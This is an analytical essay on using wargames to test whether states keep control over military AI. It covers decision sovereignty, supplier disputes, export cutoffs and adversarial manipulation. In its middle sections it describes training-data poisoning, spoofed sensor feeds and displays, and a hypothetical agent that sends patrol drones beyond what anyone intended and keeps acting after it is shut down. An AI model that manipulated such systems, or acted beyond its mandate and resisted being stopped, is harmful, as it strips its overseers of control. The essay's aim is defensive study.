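# Wargames as tests of national control over military AI

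## What wargames are and which military AI they are asked to test

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which people's decisions shape what happens next. Armed forces have played them for two centuries, on maps, on floors with model ships and around conference tables, to train officers and try out plans. Wargames have recently begun to cover artificial intelligence, which states now use to sort intelligence, draw up plans and propose targets. Much of this software comes from private companies, some of them foreign. A government that fights with it needs to know whether its own people would still control it in a crisis, and a wargame is one of the few ways to examine this because nobody can stage a real crisis.

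### Who decides the next event

Militaries run several kinds of exercise, and the names overlap badly. One question separates most of them: who or what decides the next event?

In a wargame, players make decisions, usually against an opponent who is also free to choose. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires three things: people who make decisions, some friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. The friction can come from an enemy, scarce resources, or contradictory reports.

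In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator takes participants through the events of a scenario, and they discuss what their organisation would do at each. There is usually no opponent free to choose its own moves, and the group's decisions tend not to change which event comes next. Tabletop exercises and wargames overlap, since NATO Allied Command Transformation counts the seminar game, a led discussion with no formal ruling on outcomes, as the least structured kind of wargame.

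A live exercise uses real units, networks or equipment. Its course depends partly on the directors' plan and partly on how the ships, radios and tired people perform. Definitions differ on whether a live exercise can also be a wargame. The wargaming scholar Peter Perla's 1990 definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces, excludes real forces, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes the US Navy's manoeuvres between the world wars as "live wargames". It is more useful to distinguish the two by purpose. An exercise generally checks how well people follow their training and orders, while a wargame gives them room to depart from both.

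In a red-team test, specialists try to make a working system fail. They choose what to try next, so the course of the test depends on their attempts and the system's responses. "Red team" also means the people who play the adversary in a wargame. Because the two meanings are easily confused, NATO's handbook recommends naming teams by role instead of colour.

Once a computer simulation starts, its rules determine what happens. Analysts can run it thousands of times, far more often than a group of ministers would agree to play a game. NATO's wargamers do not call a simulation a wargame if software makes all the decisions. That distinction matters here because a simulation with no people in it cannot test whether people keep control of military AI.

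### One turn of a game

In a hypothetical wargame, a coastal state rents a decision-support system from a foreign company. Such software offers assessments or options to the person making a decision. Four players sit in one room as the state's defence minister, chief of defence, head of intelligence and legal adviser. In a second room, another team plays a hostile neighbour. The turn covers six hours of a crisis.

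The umpires, who run the game and rule on the results of moves, open with an inject, an event or piece of information that they introduce during play. They tell the players that the system has reclassified three ferries overnight as probable troop transports. Ten minutes later, they add a second inject, telling the players that the supplier will take the service down for an hour to install an update.

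The minister's team argues, then writes orders to hold fire, send a patrol aircraft to look, and ask the supplier to wait. In another room, the neighbour's team has spent its turn making the ferries look hostile while it lands soldiers elsewhere. The umpires then adjudicate, which means they decide what each move leads to. They give the aircraft an even chance of arriving before dark, roll a die, and it arrives late. They also rule that the supplier's duty manager has no authority to postpone anything. Each team hears only what its side would know, and the second turn begins with the ferries in harbour and the minister's screens blank.

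Real games run on much the same cycle. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes the practice at the US Naval War College, where all three work. Both sides write orders, then a panel of experts debates the outcome using the best data it has and, quite often, dice. In other games, a computer model, fixed rules or the players' consensus decides the outcome. All of these methods give power to whoever sets them up, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns of umpires who become a "dominant player". In the invented turn, what the players learned depended heavily on the ruling about the duty manager. If the umpires had let the supplier agree, the players would have kept their system and learned nothing about their contract. The value of that ruling depends on whether anybody checked what such contracts provide.

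After the last turn, the participants review who decided what, and on which information. This may be an informal talk or a large after-action review with analysts and records. The minister learns that the ferries carried holidaymakers. She also learns that nobody in her room knew whom to call at the supplier, or whether the state had any say over the timing of updates. A state can act on the second finding even if its neighbour never behaves as the other team did.

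### Where the method came from

Modern wargaming began in Prussia. In the 1820s two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote instructions for manoeuvring troops in a game, and in 1824 the chief of the general staff recommended it to the whole army. Other countries copied it. The US Naval War College began gaming in 1887 and relied on it heavily between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz later told the college that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was a former student being generous to the college, so his remark is not a measure of how accurate the games were.

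In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, extended wargaming from battles to diplomacy. Players in their political games acted for governments, and umpires ruled on whether a move was plausible. Later crisis games also simulated decisions by governments. Proud Prophet, which US officials played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) credits the game with helping to turn US policy away from the belief that a government could control nuclear escalation.

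Armed forces have used games mainly for training, but also to explore problems they do not understand. In 1942 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used them to study how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. Players viewed the board through a screen that hid whatever a real escort commander could not have seen. The games suggested that the submarines were already among the merchant ships, which turned out to be correct.

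Games can also test a plan. In 1905 Major General Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and by then France had lost. The UK Ministry of Defence overstates some of the game's consequences, listing among them the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed the year before. But the game did show that a capability the staff believed it had would not be available when the plan called for it. Much of what officials might want to learn about their AI is likewise whether a capability they are counting on will be available when they need it.

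The technique has also been used outside war. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's Chief of Defence, writes in the foreword to the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook that his coronavirus crisis team used the Prussian method to think through the next wave of infections.

A wargame cannot settle a question on its own, and NATO's handbook states that wargames "are not validation tools by themselves". Players choose differently when they face the same situation twice, so people may draw the wrong lesson from a single run. Researchers can reduce this problem with experimental wargames, in which many groups play the same game with one condition varied.

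### The military AI in question

Three kinds of system matter here, and they differ in how much happens before a person decides.

Decision-support systems leave the decision to a person, but as Rautenbach points out, they influence how people frame a problem, which options they perceive and which they choose. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir developed and the US government owns (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that labelled drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. It marks possible targets and proposes a weapon for each.

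Maven has grown from a trial into a widely used system. A Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence agreement of 1 October opened it to every command in the Marine Corps. NATO bought a version in 2025. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The 13,000 figure is an official's boast about a programme that his own office oversees. It counts strikes and does not show how many identifications were right or how many proposals officers turned down. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

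The government owns Maven but does not make all of it. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, a Reuters report carried by Newsmax in March 2026, noted that Maven used Claude, a model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just declared a supply chain risk. Two months later the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other technology companies for AI in classified work, including the choice of targets. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, listed them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection. In Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. Having one system is convenient, but if Maven fails, the military will need to know whether any of the older ones still works.

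AI agents do more before a person sees the result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with memory, tools and a control loop that lets it take one step after another towards a goal. Command and control means directing forces by forming a picture of events, deciding, and passing orders. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network for this work. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported in *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the first uses are military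 decision-making and predictive targeting.

The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. But its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office advertises the project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Both statements can be true if the agents prepare each step and a person takes it, though it is hard to tell from a press release how much that person decides. A US Army programme for offensive cyber agents aims for more autonomy. Biddle (2026) obtained documents on the programme for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, and Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) quotes a requirement that the agents work "with minimal human oversight". It is not publicly known whether the programme has produced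 a working tool.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention. There is little public evidence about which of these weapons are in service. The US defence budget for fiscal year 2026, the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, put $9.4 billion into uncrewed aircraft and $1.7 billion into autonomous vessels, according to Tom's Hardware. Those sums do not show how many of the machines choose their own targets, since a pilot on the ground can fly an uncrewed aircraft. The Pentagon also runs Swarm Forge, a competition in which combat units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI.

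Most of these examples are American, partly because the Pentagon announces so much. Israel used the Lavender system to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Accounts of how Israeli officers checked those lists come from unnamed sources and remain largely unverified. Richard and colleagues expect several militaries to have something comparable to Agent Network, if they do not already.

The same researchers reviewed 240 practices for testing such systems and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices. For example, an agent that retains the information it gathers will have changed slightly a week after its test, even if nobody has altered it. The researchers also identified human supervision as a weak point but did not assess it, because that requires tests with human subjects. Wargames involve human subjects, so organisers can present a minister, a commander and a supplier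 with a doubtful recommendation and record what they do. National control is a state's ability to decide whether, when and how to use, change and stop an AI-enabled military system. Can a wargame show, before a war, whether a state would keep that ability when an adversary manipulates the system or events take the state by surprise?

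## What national control over military AI consists of

A state can lose one part of its control over a military system and keep the rest. In the fictional ferry crisis, the minister could order her ships to hold fire but could not delay a software update by an hour. An umpire who asked only whether she was "in control" would miss this difference, so organisers have to break national control into parts and test each one.

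### Eight parts that can fail separately

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) identifies most of the parts of national control over military AI. It defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's capacity to keep authority over a decision process that AI supports, even when a company supplies the models. It divides this capacity into six elements, and the ferries can illustrate all of them.

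Policy is control over which outputs may inform which actions. The minister's government might rule that nobody may fire on a ship just because the software has relabelled it. Routing is control over where a task goes, such as whether her staff send the ferry images to a second model or to a human analyst. Version is control over when the model changes and whether the state can keep or restore the old one. Constraint is control over the limits on what the system will do, including which requests it refuses. Audit is control over the records that would let her staff find out why the software relabelled three ferries as troop transports overnight. Action is control over final approval, which is most important when the next step is to fire.

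A state can control the policy on how its officers use military AI without controlling the constraints on what the software will do, or the reverse. For example, the minister's lawyers may allow officers to plan a strike on a port with the software, but the software may still refuse because the supplier trained it to.

Wei and Shu also describe five ways a supplier can influence these decisions without formal authority. The supplier need not be hostile for any of them to occur. It can put limits into its terms or into the model's behaviour. It can change the model. It can suspend the service, narrow it or raise the price, and even the possibility of this gives it bargaining power. It may know far more than its customer about why the model refused or altered something. Over the years, officers may also stop asking for anything the product does not offer.

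Wei and Shu call their argument "conceptual rather than experimental" and leave tests for decision sovereignty to future research. They also recommend their own architecture, the Energetic Paradigm, without disclosing its inner workings. Their list of six elements is useful because it separates failures that need different fixes, but it is not evidence that a state with all six would fare better in a crisis.

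The list needs a seventh element, continued access, because a state might have all six elements of control over a system it can no longer switch on. Wei and Shu treat withdrawal as a source of leverage and ask whether a mission could continue after a supplier pulled out. But their five routes begin with the supplier, and a supplier's own government can also cut a customer off.

The eighth element is the power to stop a system. Wei and Shu write that model outputs should stay "advisory, contestable, attributable, and interruptible", but none of the four properties they then require is a means of interruption. This is probably because they have in mind a design in which the model gives advice and a person turns it into orders. An officer can ignore bad advice, but an agent that takes one step after another may already have acted by the time anybody objects. The state's control then depends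 on whether the order to stop reaches the agent, whether it takes effect in time, and whether the forces can manage without the agent afterwards.

American law has an official counterpart to this list, although it defines a danger rather than a power. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government exclude a supplier that presents a "supply chain risk". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the definition covers anyone who might sabotage a product, add a harmful function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A separate procurement statute, Section 3252, covers only an "adversary" who does such things.

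Both statutes concern what someone else may do to a product, so they overlap with version, constraint and, on a broad reading, access. They do not cover whether a state's own officers can reconstruct a decision or stop an agent. A government that lawfully excluded every risky supplier could also be left without a system to run.

### Human control, ownership and self-sufficiency

Human control concerns whether a person makes the decision, whatever that person's nationality or employer. It can exist without national control. As Wei and Shu point out, an officer may approve every recommendation while an outside supplier determines which options the officer sees. A government could also keep national control over a weapon that selects its own targets, provided that the government alone decides where to deploy it and can alter or recall it. Many people would object to such a weapon's lack of human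 control.

Ownership is a legal right to the system, and a state may own a system without having the knowledge or access codes to change it. Self-sufficiency means making the system at home. A state can rent a foreign model and still keep a good deal of control if it can refuse updates and has practised working without the model. Making the system at home does not guarantee control, since the best-known dispute over control of military AI is between the American military and an American company.

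### A dispute over limits on use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

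The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, using facts that neither side disputes. Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found the company to be a risk. The department's chief information officer then told staff to remove the products within 180 days.

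The government's case is about who decides how the military fights. Trump wrote that this decision "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. This argument does not depend on the company's motives. According to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued in its brief for the government that a vendor who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology may create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

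Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the case in more practical terms on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what the department's contractors do. He listed more restrictions than the two in the court record.

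Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of the product, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. His public statement of 26 February accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But the company also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

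The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under Section 3252. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1. The majority held that that act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even in good faith.

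On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The surviving designation remains in force in the meantime (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

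Of the eight elements, this dispute mainly concerns constraint, which the two courts describe differently. The California court found it undisputed that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government also backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed systems. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on the company's training of the model and, as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains, on the possibility that the company might push updates.

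Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company can write one limit into a contract and train another into a model. In a crisis, officers can breach a contract and leave the dispute to lawyers, but if the model declines a task, they have to find another way to do it. Umpires therefore need to decide which kind of limit is in force before play begins.

The government never lost the power to stop using Claude, and the California court noted that the department was free to choose its vendor. Changing vendors quickly was harder. The removal order allowed 180 days, nearly five times as long as the 38 days of American strikes on Iran, although a deadline doesn't show how long replacement actually takes. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in that war even after the talks had collapsed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic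 PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company complained that the department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

### Nearly three weeks without a model

A second clash between Anthropic and the US government concerned access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans.

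The government explained little in public. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details, and that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Two weeks later, a Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). On the day of the order, Anthropic had objected that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

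On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter's statement that "a license is no longer required", and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day.

In its statement, Anthropic does not name any armed force among the customers it cut off, so the lesson for militaries is an inference. A foreign defence ministry that had built its planning around Fable 5 would have lost access in an evening and gone without it for nearly three weeks, over a concern unrelated to the ministry. Good relations with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company objected to the order but obeyed it.

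The return of the models might not have reassured such a ministry either. According to a Fortune report of 1 July 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A foreign customer would want to know whether anybody had changed the model in that time, so control over the version matters as well as access.

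### Owning the machine

India's Rafale fighters show how a state can own a system and decide when to fly it, yet need another country's help to change it. India ordered 36 Rafales from France in 2016. According to Indian press reports, France has declined to hand over the source code for the aircraft's core electronics, so India needs the French manufacturers' help to fit a missile of its own design. The full terms of the contract are not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which changes India may make alone. France has good reason to keep the code, because its own forces fly the same aircraft and a leak would endanger them.

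In peacetime this delays India and costs it money. In a war, if an enemy learned to deceive the aircraft's sensors, India might have to wait for French engineers to write a fix and for the French government to let them send it. The reported dispute is about conventional mission software, so the argument applies to AI only by analogy. But AI companies release new versions of their models every few months, so a state that rents a model will much sooner face the question of who may change it.

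A hypothetical island state has none of India's difficulties. Its engineers trained its model, which runs on its own servers, and no foreigner can alter it or take it away. During a standoff, the navy tells an agent to watch a strait and move patrol drones as needed. The agent classifies a neighbour's survey ship as a threat and sends six drones to block its path, which nobody intended. The watch officer shuts down the agent, but the drones keep following the instructions they already have, and the only engineer who can countermand them is at home asleep.

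The island owns everything and depends on nobody, but for several hours it cannot control its own drones. It had also given away more of the action element than it realised, because the navy had approved movements "as needed" without anticipating this one. A game in which somebody has to press the button and then telephone the engineer might well reveal both problems, which lawyers could have missed when checking the contract and the ownership of the code.

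### Four remedies

The most obvious remedy is to build models at home. A domestic model protects a state from another government's export controls, and it puts the supplier under the state's own courts. The supplier may still disagree with the state, as the Pentagon discovered. Few states can build a model close to the best, so many would have to choose between control and quality. A commander with a poor domestic model may also be tempted to secretly use a better foreign one.

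A cheaper option is to run a foreign model on servers that the state controls. Claude Gov offers some evidence that this protects against remote interference, since the California court found that Anthropic had no access to its technology once it was running in a national security system. A copy on the state's own machines would probably have kept working through an order like that of 12 June. But the state cannot fully inspect the model it is running. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but this offers little reassurance because all such models share the problem. The copy also keeps any limits that the supplier trained into it. Improvements and fixes still come from abroad, and without them the copy becomes steadily more out of date.

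Wei and Shu prefer replaceable suppliers. In their design, the state owns the software layer that routes tasks, applies rules, keeps logs and prompts for approval, and commercial models plug in behind it. If one supplier changes its policy or withdraws, the state substitutes another or falls back on a simpler method. They admit that ending commercial dependence altogether may be unrealistic, and aim only to stop it from giving suppliers control over decisions. The Pentagon moved in this direction when it signed agreements with seven other companies two months after its break with Anthropic.

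This remedy may not help if all the replacements become unavailable at once. The seven companies are American, so a foreign state that could switch freely among them would still be exposed to one government's export controls. A new model would also make different mistakes, so officers who had learned when to doubt the old one would have to learn again, possibly during a war. Yet another company may write the layer in the middle, as Palantir did for Maven.

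A small state may have to rely on an ally's guarantee, in which the supplier's government promises not to cut off service, or at least to give warning. Such promises are easy to make, but they are less reliable when the state needs them most, which is when the two governments disagree or the ally is frightened about its own security. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, covered any foreign national, with no exception for allies. It applied to British citizens even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

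Most states will probably combine these remedies. A locally hosted model and a well-practised fallback (a prepared way to continue a task without the preferred system) would protect a middle-sized country against more of the failures described here than an ally's promise alone. But all four remedies deal mainly with suppliers and their governments, and none would have recalled the island state's drones.

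### Questions for a game

Each element raises a question that players can answer through their actions in a game, though the game's designers have to decide how to measure the answers. The middle column shows whether the element concerns using, changing or stopping a system.

| Element | Part of national control | Question a game can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How to use it | When the system offers a convenient but doubtful assessment, do officers follow the state's rules on what it may be used for? |
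| Routing | How to use it | Can staff send an urgent task to another model or a human analyst, and do they think of doing so? |
| Version | Change | If an update arrives in mid-crisis, who can postpone or reverse it, and does the supplier comply? |
| Constraint | How to use it; change | When the system refuses a lawful order, can the state lift the limit or do the task another way in time? |
| Audit | Use, change and stop | Can staff find out why a recommendation changed before the minister has to act on it? |
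| Action | Whether and when to use it | Who actually approves the action, and could that person have said no? |
| Continued access | Whether to use it | If the supplier or its government ends the service tonight, which tasks stop, and what do commanders use instead? |
| Stopping | Stop | Who can halt the system, how long does it take, and what carries on after the order? |

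## Adversarial manipulation and how a game can represent it

Adversarial manipulation is deliberate interference with a system's data, software, suppliers or users to change what the system does or what people believe about it. It can take away parts of national control while the government still owns the system and its screens still work. The definition includes belief because an enemy who persuades officers to distrust a reliable system may not need to tamper with it.

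### What an adversary can interfere with

An adversary can target more than the AI model. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages research on this problem at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told SIGNAL Media that people have concentrated too much on the model (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). A diagram in Bastian (2025), *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight points where interference can enter a battlefield system, including the surroundings its sensors observe, the sensors themselves and the stored data. A state also depends on a supplier and on its own officers, which the diagram leaves out, so the table below adds both.

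| Target | Elements of control most at risk | What a player might see |
|---|---|---|
| What the system senses | Action | A confident but wrong assessment, such as ferries labelled as troop transports |
| What the system learned from | Version, audit | Nothing for months, then a mistake in one particular situation by a system with an excellent record |
| The software and identities around it | Routing, audit, stopping | An order that seems to come from the right person, or a display that shows drones flying home when they are not |
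| The supplier | Version, constraint, continued access | An update, a refusal or an outage, with an innocent explanation |
| The people who rely on it | Policy, action | A leaked report, true or false, that the enemy has broken into the system |

False sensor data leaves everyone's formal powers intact. In the ferry crisis, the minister still approves each shot, but she bases her approval on information the neighbour has chosen. A rule against firing on the software's label alone would protect her better than requiring another signature on the order.

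Tampering with the data a model learns from is harder to undo. Officers usually deal with a bad update by restoring last month's version, but that version may have the same fault. A log of the model's overnight activity will not show that someone altered its training data two years earlier. Umpires can write such a fault into a scenario, but playing the game cannot uncover a real one that nobody knows about.

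A disruption at the supplier is weak evidence of enemy action. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 to comply with the June directive, a customer who knew only that the service had stopped could have suspected almost anyone. An adversary may also target the people who use a system, either by spreading doubt about a good one or by leaving a compromised one alone until officers are used to accepting its advice.

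### Faults, ruses and attacks

In adversarial manipulation, an enemy deliberately targets a machine, or the people and companies around it. This differs from a malfunction, which nobody causes deliberately, and from ordinary battlefield deception, in which an enemy arranges the scene so that any observer would misread it, for example with dummy tanks or false radio traffic. Deception and manipulation sometimes overlap. Bastian's slides, for example, count a decoy and camouflage that mislead target-recognition software as attacks on AI.

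Umpires can make a workable distinction between an old-fashioned ruse and a problem with the software by asking whether the trick would also have fooled a competent analyst looking at the same scene. If the neighbour parked army lorries on the ferries' decks, the analyst would have been fooled too, and the minister is facing a ruse. If the analyst would have seen families with suitcases, either the software is faulty or somebody has interfered with it.

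The three causes call for different responses. After a malfunction, the minister needs engineers. After a ruse, she needs to check what the system reported by other means, but she can still trust it elsewhere. Manipulation casts doubt on everything else from the same source and may mean that another state has attacked hers. If she mistakes a malfunction for an attack, she may retaliate over a software error.

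All three can begin with the same line of text on a screen, so umpires could use one inject to open three different games. Evidence that distinguishes them comes later, if at all. An adversary has good reason to make interference look like a fault and may have altered the logs. The supplier may know more than the ministry, but it has a reputation to protect.

### Eligible Receiver 97

American officers faced this confusion in June 1997 during Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that did not involve AI and was held without notice to participants. According to slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, it covered crisis planning, command relationships, communications and dealings with other federal agencies. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified records. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals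 intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces that wanted to make the United States change its policy towards them. A team from several agencies had to recommend responses.

The exercise combined discussion with real intrusion. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the attack on power grids and emergency telephone lines was a tabletop game that supplied events for the next stage, in which the red team entered the computers of US Pacific Command. The red team used only software available on the internet. Slides that Martelle examined suggest a third, physical part, in which participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship.

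Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said the team had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and had done only about 30% of what it could have. He was judging his own success, but there is other evidence of damage. According to the department's slides, work to restore systems was still going on about three weeks after the exercise. A later National Academies study concluded that exercises like this one had raised doubts about whether military command systems would work properly under attack.

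The defenders had trouble working out what was happening to them. Major General Byron, in his *Observation Report*, wrote that it was "not easy to judge the threshold" between a series of crimes and a concerted attack on the country. That judgment determined whether the police or the armed forces should take charge. The slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Pride*, which briefed players on the fictional crisis, said only that North Korea and Iran were "probably cooperating". Security Magazine also reports that the exercise uncovered real foreign spies in the networks. William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, recalled twenty years later that most people reacted with disbelief. If his recollection is right, the spies had gone unnoticed until the exercise.

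The exercise's effect on commanders' trust in their systems is harder to determine. The red team had altered e-mails to make them seem to come from legitimate senders and had disrupted links between national leaders and military commands, so commanders would have had good reason to doubt what their screens showed. The released records describe the damage to the networks but contain little about what commanders believed, and the department withheld many of its after-action slides. Its institutional response is better documented. In December 1998 it set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command.

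Byron identified a weakness in Eligible Receiver that tests of national control should avoid. The organisers gave the Joint Staff's policy planners no explicit role, and when the planners tried to explain what a strategic attack by another state would imply, somebody dismissed this as "irrelevant to the exercise". As a result, the exercise showed a good deal about whether technicians could keep intruders out but much less about what a government would decide once they were in.

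### How doubt weakens a warning

Suspicion can do a lot of damage before anyone has proved anything. Suppose a warning system detects 95% of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm 2% of the time when no attack is coming. Before any alert, the players put the chance of an attack at 10%. In 1,000 such situations, the system would raise 95 true alerts in the 100 with real preparations and 18 false ones in the other 900. An alert therefore raises the chance of attack from 10% to 95 in 113, or about 84%.

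Suppose the players think there is a 20% chance that the adversary has rigged the feed to show an alert whether or not there is an attack. In 800 of the 1,000 situations, the system works as before and gives 76 true alerts and about 14 false ones. In the other 200, it always gives an alert, but only 20 of those alerts coincide with a real attack. That makes 96 true alerts out of about 290, so the same alert now raises the chance of attack only to about 33%.

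Doubt alone has made the system much less useful. Nobody has shown that the sensors or software were tampered with, and they may be as accurate as ever. An alert still more than triples the estimated chance of attack, but a minister who would mobilise at 84% might well wait at 33%. Much smaller doubts also make an alert weaker evidence of attack. If players give a 5% chance that the feed is rigged, an alert means a 61% chance of attack, and at 10% it means slightly less than an even chance.

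The alert should also make the players trust their own equipment less. About 200 of the 290 alerts come from a rigged feed, so an alert raises the probability that the feed is rigged from 20% to about 69%. Players who reason well may therefore spend the next hour investigating their own computers instead of the border.

The harm caused by doubt depends on what the players suspect. If they fear that the adversary is forcing alerts, they can still trust the system when it is silent. If they fear that the adversary is suppressing alerts, an alert still means an 84% chance of attack, but the chance of attack during a silence rises from about 0.6% to 2.6%. If an inject describes the system only as one that "may be compromised", players can't tell whether to doubt its alerts or its silence.

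A second source can restore most of the lost confidence in an alarm. If a patrol aircraft is as accurate as the warning system and nobody doubts its crew, a second alarm from the aircraft raises the estimated chance of attack from 33% to about 96%. This works only if the two sources can't fail together, so a second model fed by the same sensors would not be enough. The calculation also assumes that the adversary is equally likely to rig the feed whether or not it means to attack. That is doubtful in a real crisis, because the rigging would probably be part of the adversary's plan.

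### Hacking Nuclear Stability

Cabinets do not make calculations like these when they hear that an enemy may be inside their systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people do react, using an experimental wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The game involved cyberattacks on the systems that carry nuclear orders and did not test AI, so its lessons for military AI are inferences.

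Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour claimed a disputed region and stirred up an uprising there. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues ran the game at eleven venues, including Harvard, the Naval War College, and sites in Norway and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and most were senior professionals. Only about 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts.

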